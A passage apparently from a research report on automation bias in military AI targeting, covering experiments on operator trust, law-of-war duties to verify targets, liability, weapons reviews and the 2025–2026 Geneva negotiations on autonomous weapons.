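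That account goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's sense of transparency, trust or views on responsibility. Receiving explanations correlated at 0.04 with helpful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones, and both correlations could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that people who feel they understand a machine tend to follow it than that explanations themselves do harm.

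Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one of those studies, radiologists who saw heatmaps of suspicious areas in breast scans did better when the AI was right but tended to over-diagnose when it was wrong. Similarly, the extra detail that made Israeli personnel as willing to accept software sources as human ones may not have made their decisions more accurate.

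### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to stop people from accepting advice automatically. An interface may require users to answer before they see the advice, show the advice only when they ask for it, or make them wait for it. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

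| | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about the ingredient followed | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right ingredient chosen on questions where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right ingredient chosen on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing made people much less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did far worse on those questions than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Over 100 questions, forcing therefore gained about five right answers when the AI was wrong and lost about four when it was right. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, the share of wrong advice followed fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference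 that could be due to chance.

This exchange would suit an officer who fears wrongful attacks most, but it is uncertain whether it would carry over to her work. In their review, Raees and Papangelis class cognitive forcing as beneficial, and explanations by example and displays of uncertainty as having no effect. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

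Requiring people to make their own judgement before they see an AI's advice can also lead them to trust it too little or too much. Romeo and Conti report that, in medical diagnosis, doctors who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Some of those who judged first clung to their own answers when the AI disagreed, while others came to trust it too much because it had agreed with them.

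An interface can reserve forcing for moments when it is likely to help. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, users who rated their trust above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. The pause gave them a chance to reconsider before accepting the advice, and it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Users whose trust was below 5 had to wait ten seconds before the advice appeared, while a message showed that the AI was thinking. This pause gave them no new reason to believe the AI, and they rejected correct advice as often as before.

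### Prompts to consider alternatives

A prompt can supply such reasons, or reasons for doubt. In *Adjust for Trust*, the interface showed arguments for the advice when a user's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. Using both in the same session reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue for similar tools on ethical rather than experimental grounds. These include "reflection machines", which prompt operators to examine their reasoning, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a conclusion.

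A prompt can improve sensitivity only if it brings up different information for right and wrong outputs. If software can produce an equally plausible objection to every target, an officer who reads the objections will probably reject more of both the correct and incorrect targets. "What else could this building be?" is a better prompt if she can then open a recent photograph, because the answer depends on the building. Without another source, she can only imagine alternatives.

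### Training people on failures

Trainers can show operators the system's mistakes before they rely on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the others heard only that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

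People apparently learned only about the particular failure they had seen. If so, a crew that has practised with examples of the system missing missiles may still accept a false "missile" label. Patriot crews would then have needed examples of the system mistaking aircraft for missiles.

Exposure to failures can also lower trust too far. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Trainers who show failures should therefore also show where the system works well, in realistic proportions, or at least tell crews that the proportions are artificial.

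Simple instructions seem less effective than experience. In a study of software for selecting job applicants, also covered by Romeo and Conti, people who knew that the AI might err checked it more, but reminders of their responsibility made no significant difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. This is compatible with the result from Bahner and colleagues, whose training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

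Training people to do the task themselves may help more than warning them about the machine. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which non-experts who were taught about the subject relied less on wrong predictions, and another in which nurses and doctors trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. The West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* may likewise have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. Such skill gives operators grounds for doubt that are independent of the software, so it can improve sensitivity as well as change bias.

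These experiments provide little evidence of how long any benefit lasts, because participants took about 15 minutes on average in *To Trust or to Think* and two hours in the vehicle experiment. The effect of failure training may well fade. An operator who sees five failures in 50 practice outputs, and then notices none in 450 outputs on duty, has seen an overall failure rate of 1 percent instead of 10. She is right to trust the system more if it really is that reliable, but she needs retraining if she has just stopped noticing its failures. Her commander can find out which is true only by giving her a test with known answers.

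### When there are only seconds

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the longest wait in *To Trust or to Think* would have used half of it. A ten-second pause on each nomination would take only five minutes of every hour for a targeting cell that handles 30 an hour, but a crew facing 30 missiles at once would not have time for it.

Displays work better than pauses when time is short, but their benefit is limited. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display sped up decisions made under a 25-second limit. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared that with a 12-second limit. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. The fuller display still helped, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure. Giving operators control over the display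 may not solve this either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people who chose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

Requiring a first judgement also slows operators in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, with similar accuracy. An air-defence crew might reasonably work that way, but a cell planning the next day's strikes has time to make its own judgement first.

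However, more time does not necessarily improve judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Since they chose how long to take, harder cases may have caused both the delay and the rejections. Reports on the effect of deadlines conflict. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people who had already given a first answer were influenced more by the AI's advice when they had less time for the final decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment with the same design in which people with more time were more likely to accept the advice. Extra time probably helps most when the operator has something to check.

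Commanders can create that time by limiting nominations to the number their analysts can properly check. The limit also delays correct nominations, which matters little for a bunker but a great deal for a missile launcher that is about to move.

Weapons add constraints that laboratory software does not have. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) points out that the remote operator of an uncrewed system perceives it only through the interface, and also relies on the interface to stop the weapon if events do not go as planned. Explanatory dashboards may help the operator understand the system, but Puscas warns that the added complexity can itself weaken human control. For a drone with no radio link, any remedy has to work before launch, through training, better information about the target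 area, or limits on where the drone may search.

### When an update changes the system

An improvement to a system can mislead an operator who has learned where to trust it. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles, 800 in the open and 200 among trees. The old version labels all 800 in the open correctly, but only 100 of those among trees. The operator has learned to accept the labels in the open and check the rest. She catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 get through.

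The new version correctly labels 195 of the vehicles among trees and 760 of those in the open, so it makes 45 errors, down from 100. But the operator still accepts every label in the open, so all 40 errors there get through, along with one of the five among the trees if she catches errors there at the same rate as before. The number of errors that get through has risen from 20 to 41, even though the software makes fewer errors and the operator is doing what she learned from experience.

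*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a condition that would prevent this. An update is compatible with a user's understanding if the new version is right on every input where she trusts the system and the old version was right. The new version in the example fails because it makes 40 errors where the operator had learned not to look for any. The condition is strict, since a single new error of this kind violates it. A buyer could instead count the new errors in cases that operators normally accept without checking, and weigh them against the errors the update removes.

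Operators may not discover the change by themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse, and evidence that simply telling people about an update can help restore trust after a failure. But the operator in the example would not know from the word "updated" alone that she should start checking vehicles in the open. She needs to know where the software has changed, and to practise on those cases before she uses it on duty.

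Weapons that continue to learn in service make this harder, because their behaviour can change without a new version to tell operators about. Puscas argues that operators of these weapons will need additional training to keep their understanding and expectations accurate. An armed force could instead freeze the software between scheduled updates and retest crews and software together at each update. That would delay improvements, including urgent ones if an enemy had just learned how to fool the current version.

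## What the law of war asks of someone who relies on a machine

Under the law of war, an officer who relies on software to find a target has the same duties as one who relies on a scout or a photograph, because the law regulates attacks and has no rule on how much anyone may trust a machine. Most of the officer's duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

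By June 2025, 175 states, including Russia and Ukraine, had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, still applies to those three. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says the duty to verify targets is likely part of customary law.

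### The duties of an attacker

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An army lorry that has lain wrecked in a ditch for a month is therefore not a military objective, even if it is correctly recognised as an army lorry, because destroying it would gain nothing.

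Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 adds a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. These rules help only if someone has doubts, and an officer who completely trusts a wrong label has none. Similarly, staff who believe an old database entry may never learn that a building is a school.

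The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that a commander may attack only if she is convinced, on all the information she has, that the target is military, and that bombing on suspicion alone violates the principle of distinction. It questions American strikes in Iraq in 2003 that used satellite-phone intercepts to locate enemy leaders, because a phone may have changed hands. Britain takes a looser view. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

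On either view, a "hostile" label that is right 49 percent of the time is not enough by itself, though lawyers could disagree about one that is right 90 percent of the time. They cannot settle that disagreement by weighing the harm from each kind of error, as the earlier calculation did, because that method would sometimes permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. The ship's crew in that example would fire if the chance of a missile were 10 percent. An officer on land who used the same threshold for vehicles would break the rule of doubt, however much she feared missing a threat.

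Proportionality applies even when the target is certainly military. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but the estimate does not settle whether that number is excessive. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, warns that decision-support systems may worsen the risks of relying on numbers to make this judgment. One of its examples is the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. If the cut-off is five and the software predicts three deaths, an officer may feel free to proceed, although three deaths could be excessive when the target is a single motorcycle courier.

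*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, a chapter from December 2025, argues that AI is making these open standards more mechanical and objective. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) treats a similar development as a danger, because over-reliance on models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires. Both could be right, since a recorded estimate makes it easier to see what an officer expected but may also discourage her from asking what the software left out.

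Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. In Wolf's reading, a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff or a greater chance that the target escapes. The duty is one of effort, so hitting a right or wrong target does not by itself prove whether the officer met it.

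### When the weapon chooses the target

With an autonomous weapon, the officer must do all this before she knows what it will hit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because anyone in the area who fits its target profile is in danger from then on. The report concludes that the user needs to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them.

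Her assumptions must also stay true until the weapon strikes. If she sends it against a village that was empty at dawn and families return at noon, her judgement was sound when she made it but no longer holds. Without a radio link she cannot cancel the attack, so she needs stronger grounds for launching it, or a much shorter time limit.

Some of the experts Boulanin and colleagues consulted think better technology could eventually reduce the control users need. Others think the law requires people to make these judgements however capable the weapon is. Both groups accept three kinds of limit for now: on the weapon's targets, area and running time; on where people use it, for example only where there are no civilians; and on how users supervise it. A commander who sent the classifier from the earlier example down the road, where 98 of its 193 targets would be harmless, would have great difficulty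 showing that she had directed the attack at military objectives. She would have a much better case in the trench line, where about 2 percent of its targets would be harmless, but would still have to take feasible steps to reduce that figure.

### A flagged truck and a reasonable commander

Courts judge such decisions by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him, but the tribunal judged the situation as it had appeared to him. Algeria's declaration on joining the Protocol, reproduced by the WIPO legal database, likewise makes the circumstances, means and information available at the time decisive. However sincere the commander was, the decision must still be one that a reasonable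 commander in the same position could have reached by making proper use of the available information.

Suppose software flags a pickup on a country road as carrying rockets. About nine in ten of its flags on this road have been right. An officer looks at the same video for 20 seconds, sees long shapes in the back, which are actually irrigation pipes, and approves a strike. The truck is driving away from the front and threatens nobody. A second drone could have given her a close view within three minutes.

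She probably broke the duty to verify, because one flag in ten was wrong, a better check was available, and waiting would have done little harm. Her own look added little because the shapes that caused the software's error also misled her. She would have broken the same duty if the truck had been carrying rockets, though probably nobody would have investigated.

Now suppose the truck has stopped and its crew seem to be aiming a launcher at a nearby base. They could fire rockets within a minute, so 20 seconds of checking may be all that is feasible. The urgency reduces how much she must check, but the rule of doubt still applies, and she must hold fire if she still seriously doubts that she is looking at a launcher. Often the behaviour that makes the decision urgent is also evidence about the target, since farmers carrying pipes would not usually aim them at a military base.

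A long queue of target nominations is a weaker excuse for a hurried approval than an imminent launch. Wolf's account treats staff time as a military burden, but if an attack on a truck can wait three minutes, a planner's demand for 30 approvals an hour does not make it urgent. Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks, so the planner may have broken it even if the officer could not slow down.

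The value of the check depends on the software's known error rate. Suppose the second drone's view would expose half of the software's mistakes. If 20 flags in 100 are wrong, the check would prevent ten wrongful attacks for every 100 flags. If one in 100 is wrong, it would prevent one for every 200. Skipping a three-minute check is much easier to justify in the second case, though she should still wait if the delay had no disadvantage. If nobody knows the error rate, finding it out is itself a precaution, which Wolf puts first. An officer on duty cannot run trials, but she can ask for the figure, and her superiors should have obtained it before they gave her the software.

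Finally, suppose a patrol had reported that farmers were moving pipes along the road that morning. If such a report is three times as likely when a flagged truck is harmless as when it is hostile, the chance that this truck carries rockets falls from 90 to 75 percent. If it is nine times as likely, the chance falls to 50 percent. In either case she needs more information before she attacks, and if she cannot get it she should let the truck go. If the report arrives after she has approved the strike, she must reconsider. If it shows that the truck is harmless, she must stop the strike if she can.

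This test prevents over-trust from becoming an automatic excuse. But if most trained officers would have accepted the flag, a court might conclude that accepting it was reasonable, and widespread automation bias would then lower the standard. A better comparison is with an officer who knows the system's limits and the evidence that people tend to defer to such systems, because armed forces can teach both.

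### When distrust breaks the law

Refusing to use a machine can also breach the duty to verify. Quéguiner argues that Article 57 requires a state to use the most effective means reasonably available, though it does not oblige the state to own sophisticated equipment. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor similarly held that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets (quoted in Wolf).

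Suppose a unit has a heat sensor that detects people in 80 of every 100 occupied buildings. An officer who looks at ordinary video finds them in 50. If the two methods miss people independently, an officer who used both would find them in 90. She leaves the sensor off because she dislikes it, and a strike kills a family that the sensor would have detected. If switching it on would have taken a minute and the strike could have waited, she failed to take a feasible precaution.

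Her position would be better if she had a good reason for her distrust, for example if the sensor works badly in hot weather and the day was hot. Even then, a report of people inside would be a reason to look again. So would a warning that the data was old. If commanders bypassed such warnings before the strike on the school in Minab, as CNN's sources say, they would have to show that no further check was feasible.

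The duty depends on what equipment is available, so a rich army may have to do more than a poor one. It also covers only part of the harm that under-trust can cause. If a crew loses its own ship because it distrusted its missile defences, that alone is not a failure to protect civilians. The same distrust in a crew defending a city might be such a failure, because Article 58 requires parties to protect civilians under their control as far as feasible, though it does not mention air defence.

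### Who answers for a wrongful attack

A state can breach the law of war without any individual committing a crime. An officer who makes every feasible check and is reasonably mistaken has broken no rule. If she carelessly skips a check, she may put her state in breach of Article 57 and may face discipline. Carelessness alone is generally not a war crime, but deliberately attacking someone she knows to be a civilian is.

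Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, lies between negligence and intent. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In the 2003 case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think this excludes recklessness.

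Over-trust does not fit these categories well. An operator is reckless only if she is aware of the risk, and trusting the software more makes her less aware of it. Operators with the worst automation bias may therefore be the hardest to convict. Training operators on the software's error rate would make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

If an officer knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and approves 30 without checking them, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is wrong. A prosecutor could argue that she knew she would attack civilians. Her lawyer could reply that she believed each person, taken separately, was probably a fighter. The reply is weaker if she had time to check and chose not to, because she accepted errors she could have prevented.

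Under the Protocol, commanders must prevent breaches by their subordinates. They can be responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a breach was coming and did not do what they feasibly could to stop it. A commander who has seen logs of 20-second approvals and reports of dead civilians has such information, and could be responsible if she leaves the procedure unchanged. At the International Criminal Court, however, command responsibility requires a crime by the subordinates, so a case on that basis may fail if they were only negligent. Software does not count as a subordinate. If the commander chose the confidence threshold or ordered the short checks, the stronger case against her may be that she planned the attacks herself.

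Investigators may still blame the operator, because her name is the last on the record. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which many people's decisions, from design onwards, shape a system's behaviour, while its opacity makes a particular output hard to explain. An engineer may have hidden the uncertainty to keep the screen simple, a buyer may have skipped tests in bad weather, and a planner may have set the quota. Quéguiner argues that there are as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, and decision-makers for misusing reliable information.

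This is sound in principle but hard to apply to a software company, whose engineers usually do not plan or decide on any particular attack. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court can find an individual guilty. That matters to the victims, but it does not stop an army from punishing an operator for a failure she had no means to detect.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They draw on reports about Israel's use of these systems and challenge the common view that the systems merely assist people. If they are right, an inquiry into a strike should start before the human approval, with how the software came to nominate the target.

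### What a weapons review should test

Article 36 requires states to examine problems of this kind before a weapon reaches the operator. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether decision-support systems do. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that they do if they are built into a weapon platform or influence how people use weapons, but states have not examined the question systematically.

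Reviewers could test the weapon alone or together with the kind of people who will use it. There are good reasons to test it alone. Article 36 concerns weapons and methods, and a rifle does not become unlawful because a careless soldier might misuse it. Crews also change, so a result from one crew may not hold for the next, and it takes hundreds of trials to show that a single operator rarely follows wrong advice. A manufacturer could also get a poor system through review by choosing unusually good operators for the test.

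The opposing argument is that Article 36 covers a weapon's "employment", and people are part of how an army employs it. This argument is strongest for decision-support systems, because they attack nobody until a person acts. Wolf would judge whether a method of targeting distinguishes well enough by combining the software's rate of false targets with how often operators catch them. As in the earlier examples, more accurate software can let more errors through if its operators check less, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

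Reviews therefore have more reason to include users when the legality of attacks depends on the errors those users catch. Reviewers could still assess the weapon alone first, since a crew cannot make a weapon lawful if nobody can direct it at a military objective. They could then test it with ordinary crews at the expected pace and approve it only for use under those conditions. For an autonomous weapon, the tests would cover how commanders choose the area and time limit, because nobody checks each target after that choice.

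New software or a faster pace would call for another review. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two Dutch military scholars, asks whether Article 36 reviews can work at all for systems that adapt after approval. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for states to develop common good practice on testing and legal reviews. At present, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether any operators took part.

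## Which rules already mention operators' trust

Several international and national texts tell armed forces what users of military AI should understand, and at least two of them name automation bias. Most are political commitments or internal policies, not law. None gives a figure for how often an operator may follow wrong output.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The United Nations expert group in Geneva has negotiated a text on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense has Directive 3000.09, the British Ministry of Defence has a policy called JSP 936, and NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI. The European Union's AI Act also mentions automation bias but excludes military systems.

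| Text | What it asks for | Who should comply | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Training in capabilities and limitations, and to reduce automation bias | States that endorse it | "Should"; not legally binding |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | Measures against automation bias; training; understandable interfaces | Parties to the weapons convention, if they adopt it | "Should"; provisional |
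| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; training; understandable interfaces; realistic tests | US Department of Defense | Mandatory within the department |
| JSP 936 (2024) | People who appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | British Ministry of Defence and armed forces | "Must", as internal policy |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI that is appropriately understandable | NATO members | Political commitment |

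### The Political Declaration

Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what it can and cannot do. The training should enable them to make judgements suited to the context and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The commitment covers military AI in general, so it applies to software that nominates targets as well as to weapons. It also covers people who approve the use of AI, such as a commander who accepts a damage estimate without seeing how the software produced it.

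The declaration's weakness is that its only remedy for automation bias is training. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another. Training would also do little for an officer with 20 seconds to approve each target. A government could give its analysts a one-hour lecture and say it had kept its promise, since the declaration provides for no inspections.

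The declaration does not mention under-trust. Training in a system's capabilities could still reduce it, for example by showing a crew that a sensor they distrust works well at night. But a trainer who had to show results only on automation bias would have no reason to check whether her students had started to reject correct advice.

### What the Geneva draft asks of states

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that states can extend with protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The GGE on LAWS had a provisional text in December 2025, on the understanding that no part was final until states agreed on the whole.

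Under that text, states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They should use testing, guidance and training to ensure that operators and the responsible chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

Other clauses would reduce how much a user has to take on trust. States should limit a weapon's target types, area, duration and number of engagements. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This would protect a crew from a weapon that no longer behaves as it did when they trained with it.

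The draft uses "should" for all these measures but "must" for individual accountability. If it became a treaty unchanged, states would have to hold an operator accountable for a wrongful attack but would have no equally firm duty to give her an interface she could understand.

The December draft has a clause on automation bias but none on under-trust. A general warning to distrust the software would count as a measure against automation bias, even if it mainly made operators reject more correct advice, as in the earlier example. Such a warning could make an air-defence crew less safe while its government complied with the text.

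### How the clause on bias changed

The May 2025 draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. The later version changed this wording to "prevent and mitigate" and dropped a reference to AI models, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

The new wording is stronger in one respect. Under the old version, a state could comply by detecting bias and doing nothing about it, because "or" made any one of the three steps enough. But "as much as possible" gives states an excuse to do little. The new wording also drops "detect", which weakens it because a commander who has never tested how often her operators follow wrong output cannot tell whether her measures have made any difference.

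Ukraine proposed replacing "should" with "must" in the paragraphs on bias in data and automation bias, according to a transcript of the session on 2 September, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions states must take in attack or defence, and that precautions are "a duty, not an option". Peru preferred to replace "as much as possible" in the paragraph on data bias with "to the extent feasible", which is closer to the wording of existing law on precautions.

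In Ukraine's view, "must" would only describe what the law already requires. The word could still be useful, because Article 57 does not mention automation bias and a government could deny that its duties under that article cover training or screen design. But according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said before the final text was adopted that it understood every "must" as reflecting only the obligations each state already had. A government that took this position could accept Ukraine's wording and still deny that it had to do anything new.

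### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Another clause deleted from an earlier draft had asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch wanted it restored because it considers these qualities essential to meaningful human control.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to a trench line. Its effects are predictable if she can tell beforehand what it is likely to hit, and reliable if it performs consistently under those conditions. They are traceable if investigators can later reconstruct how it came to attack a particular object, and explainable if someone can give her the reasons in terms she can use.

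Predictability and reliability matter most for appropriate trust, because without them even a well-trained commander has no sound basis for deciding how much to trust the drone. Traceability helps investigators find out afterwards whether she trusted it too much. Explainability has weaker support, because experiments with explanations have had mixed results.

By July 2026 the four terms were back in the draft, which the ICRC welcomed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It linked the terms to the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In its view, the two provisions together put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

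In September states argued about how demanding the terms should be. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript. A qualifier like this is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but states can still disagree about how much is enough.

Britain wanted the clause to focus on whether the system's behaviour and outputs are explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It also pointed out that engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the system's data, history and decision logic, not that they can trace an attack to an accountable person.

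Speakers for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security doubted that the four labels belonged in one clause, because states did not agree on their meaning. They proposed putting the substance elsewhere in the text, partly by adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could review how a weapon functioned. This was the most practical suggestion for measuring reliance, although the logs would have to cover the operator as well as the weapon.

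### From "understood" to "can be understood"

The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on 3 September. It changed what states were asked to ensure, from people understanding the weapons to the weapons being able to be understood. He explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", according to that day's United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report the next day. When he presented it the following week, he again described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

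Suppose an army buys an attack drone with a clear manual and a well-designed screen, but sends it to a unit that has had no time to read the manual. The operators do not understand the drone, even though it can be understood. The army would have fallen short under the December wording, but it might not under the new wording unless it had also neglected a separate provision on training.

In den Bosch was right that no government can guarantee what a soldier thinks. But an army can test whether she understands a weapon well enough to use it, for instance by checking how well she predicts its errors. States could have kept the stronger wording by defining understanding through such a test.

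It is less certain what happened to the clause on automation bias. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias in the draft of 3 September. After the text was adopted, Austria complained that it had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The December wording may therefore not match what the group finally agreed on bias.

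### Control exercised before launch

States also argued over the order of two words. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to another United Nations transcript from the September session, Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain also supported it. Greece and Canada preferred the original but would accept the new version.

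Singapore said continuous control might be impossible in air defence, for example, where a threat can arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them.

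If a commander controls a weapon mainly through limits she sets before launch, a rule that addresses operators' automation bias only while the weapon is running could apply too late.

The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander who sends a weapon against buses has to trust both its ability to recognise a bus and her own information about how the bus is being used. With a tank, wrong information about its current use is much less likely to cause a mistake. The restriction would make appropriate trust easier to achieve without placing any demands on the operator's psychology, but the July draft no longer included it.

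### Which systems the Geneva text covers

According to the United Nations, the chair recorded the group's understanding before the adoption that whether the Geneva text covers a system depends on the system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. The text would therefore seem to cover a Patriot battery even when its crew fires it manually, because it can also fire automatically.

The chair also distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group that military personnel have identified. A drone that searches an area for any tank is covered, but one sent against a particular formation of tanks may not be. This could exclude the swarm in the earlier example, whose targets scatter before it arrives. The swarm's commander would still have to trust the software to find the right vehicles, perhaps more than she expected to.

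The text excludes decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven unless they form part of an autonomous weapon. A rule on automation bias in the text would therefore not have applied to the approvals in Gaza or the strike in Minab. This is a serious gap, because automation bias mostly concerns people who receive a machine's output and must decide what to do with it.

### What the Review Conference decided

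The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, as Jurist reported on 22 November. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

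Other states had explained their positions in September. Türkiye did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. In a short statement, China called for a mandate that everyone could accept but did not specify what form the result should take. Austria argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disagreements.

Russia also made the argument that comes closest to a concern about under-trust. According to the United Nations, it told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harmful effects of their use. But Russia was arguing against new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. It did not propose testing whether crews distrust good weapons.

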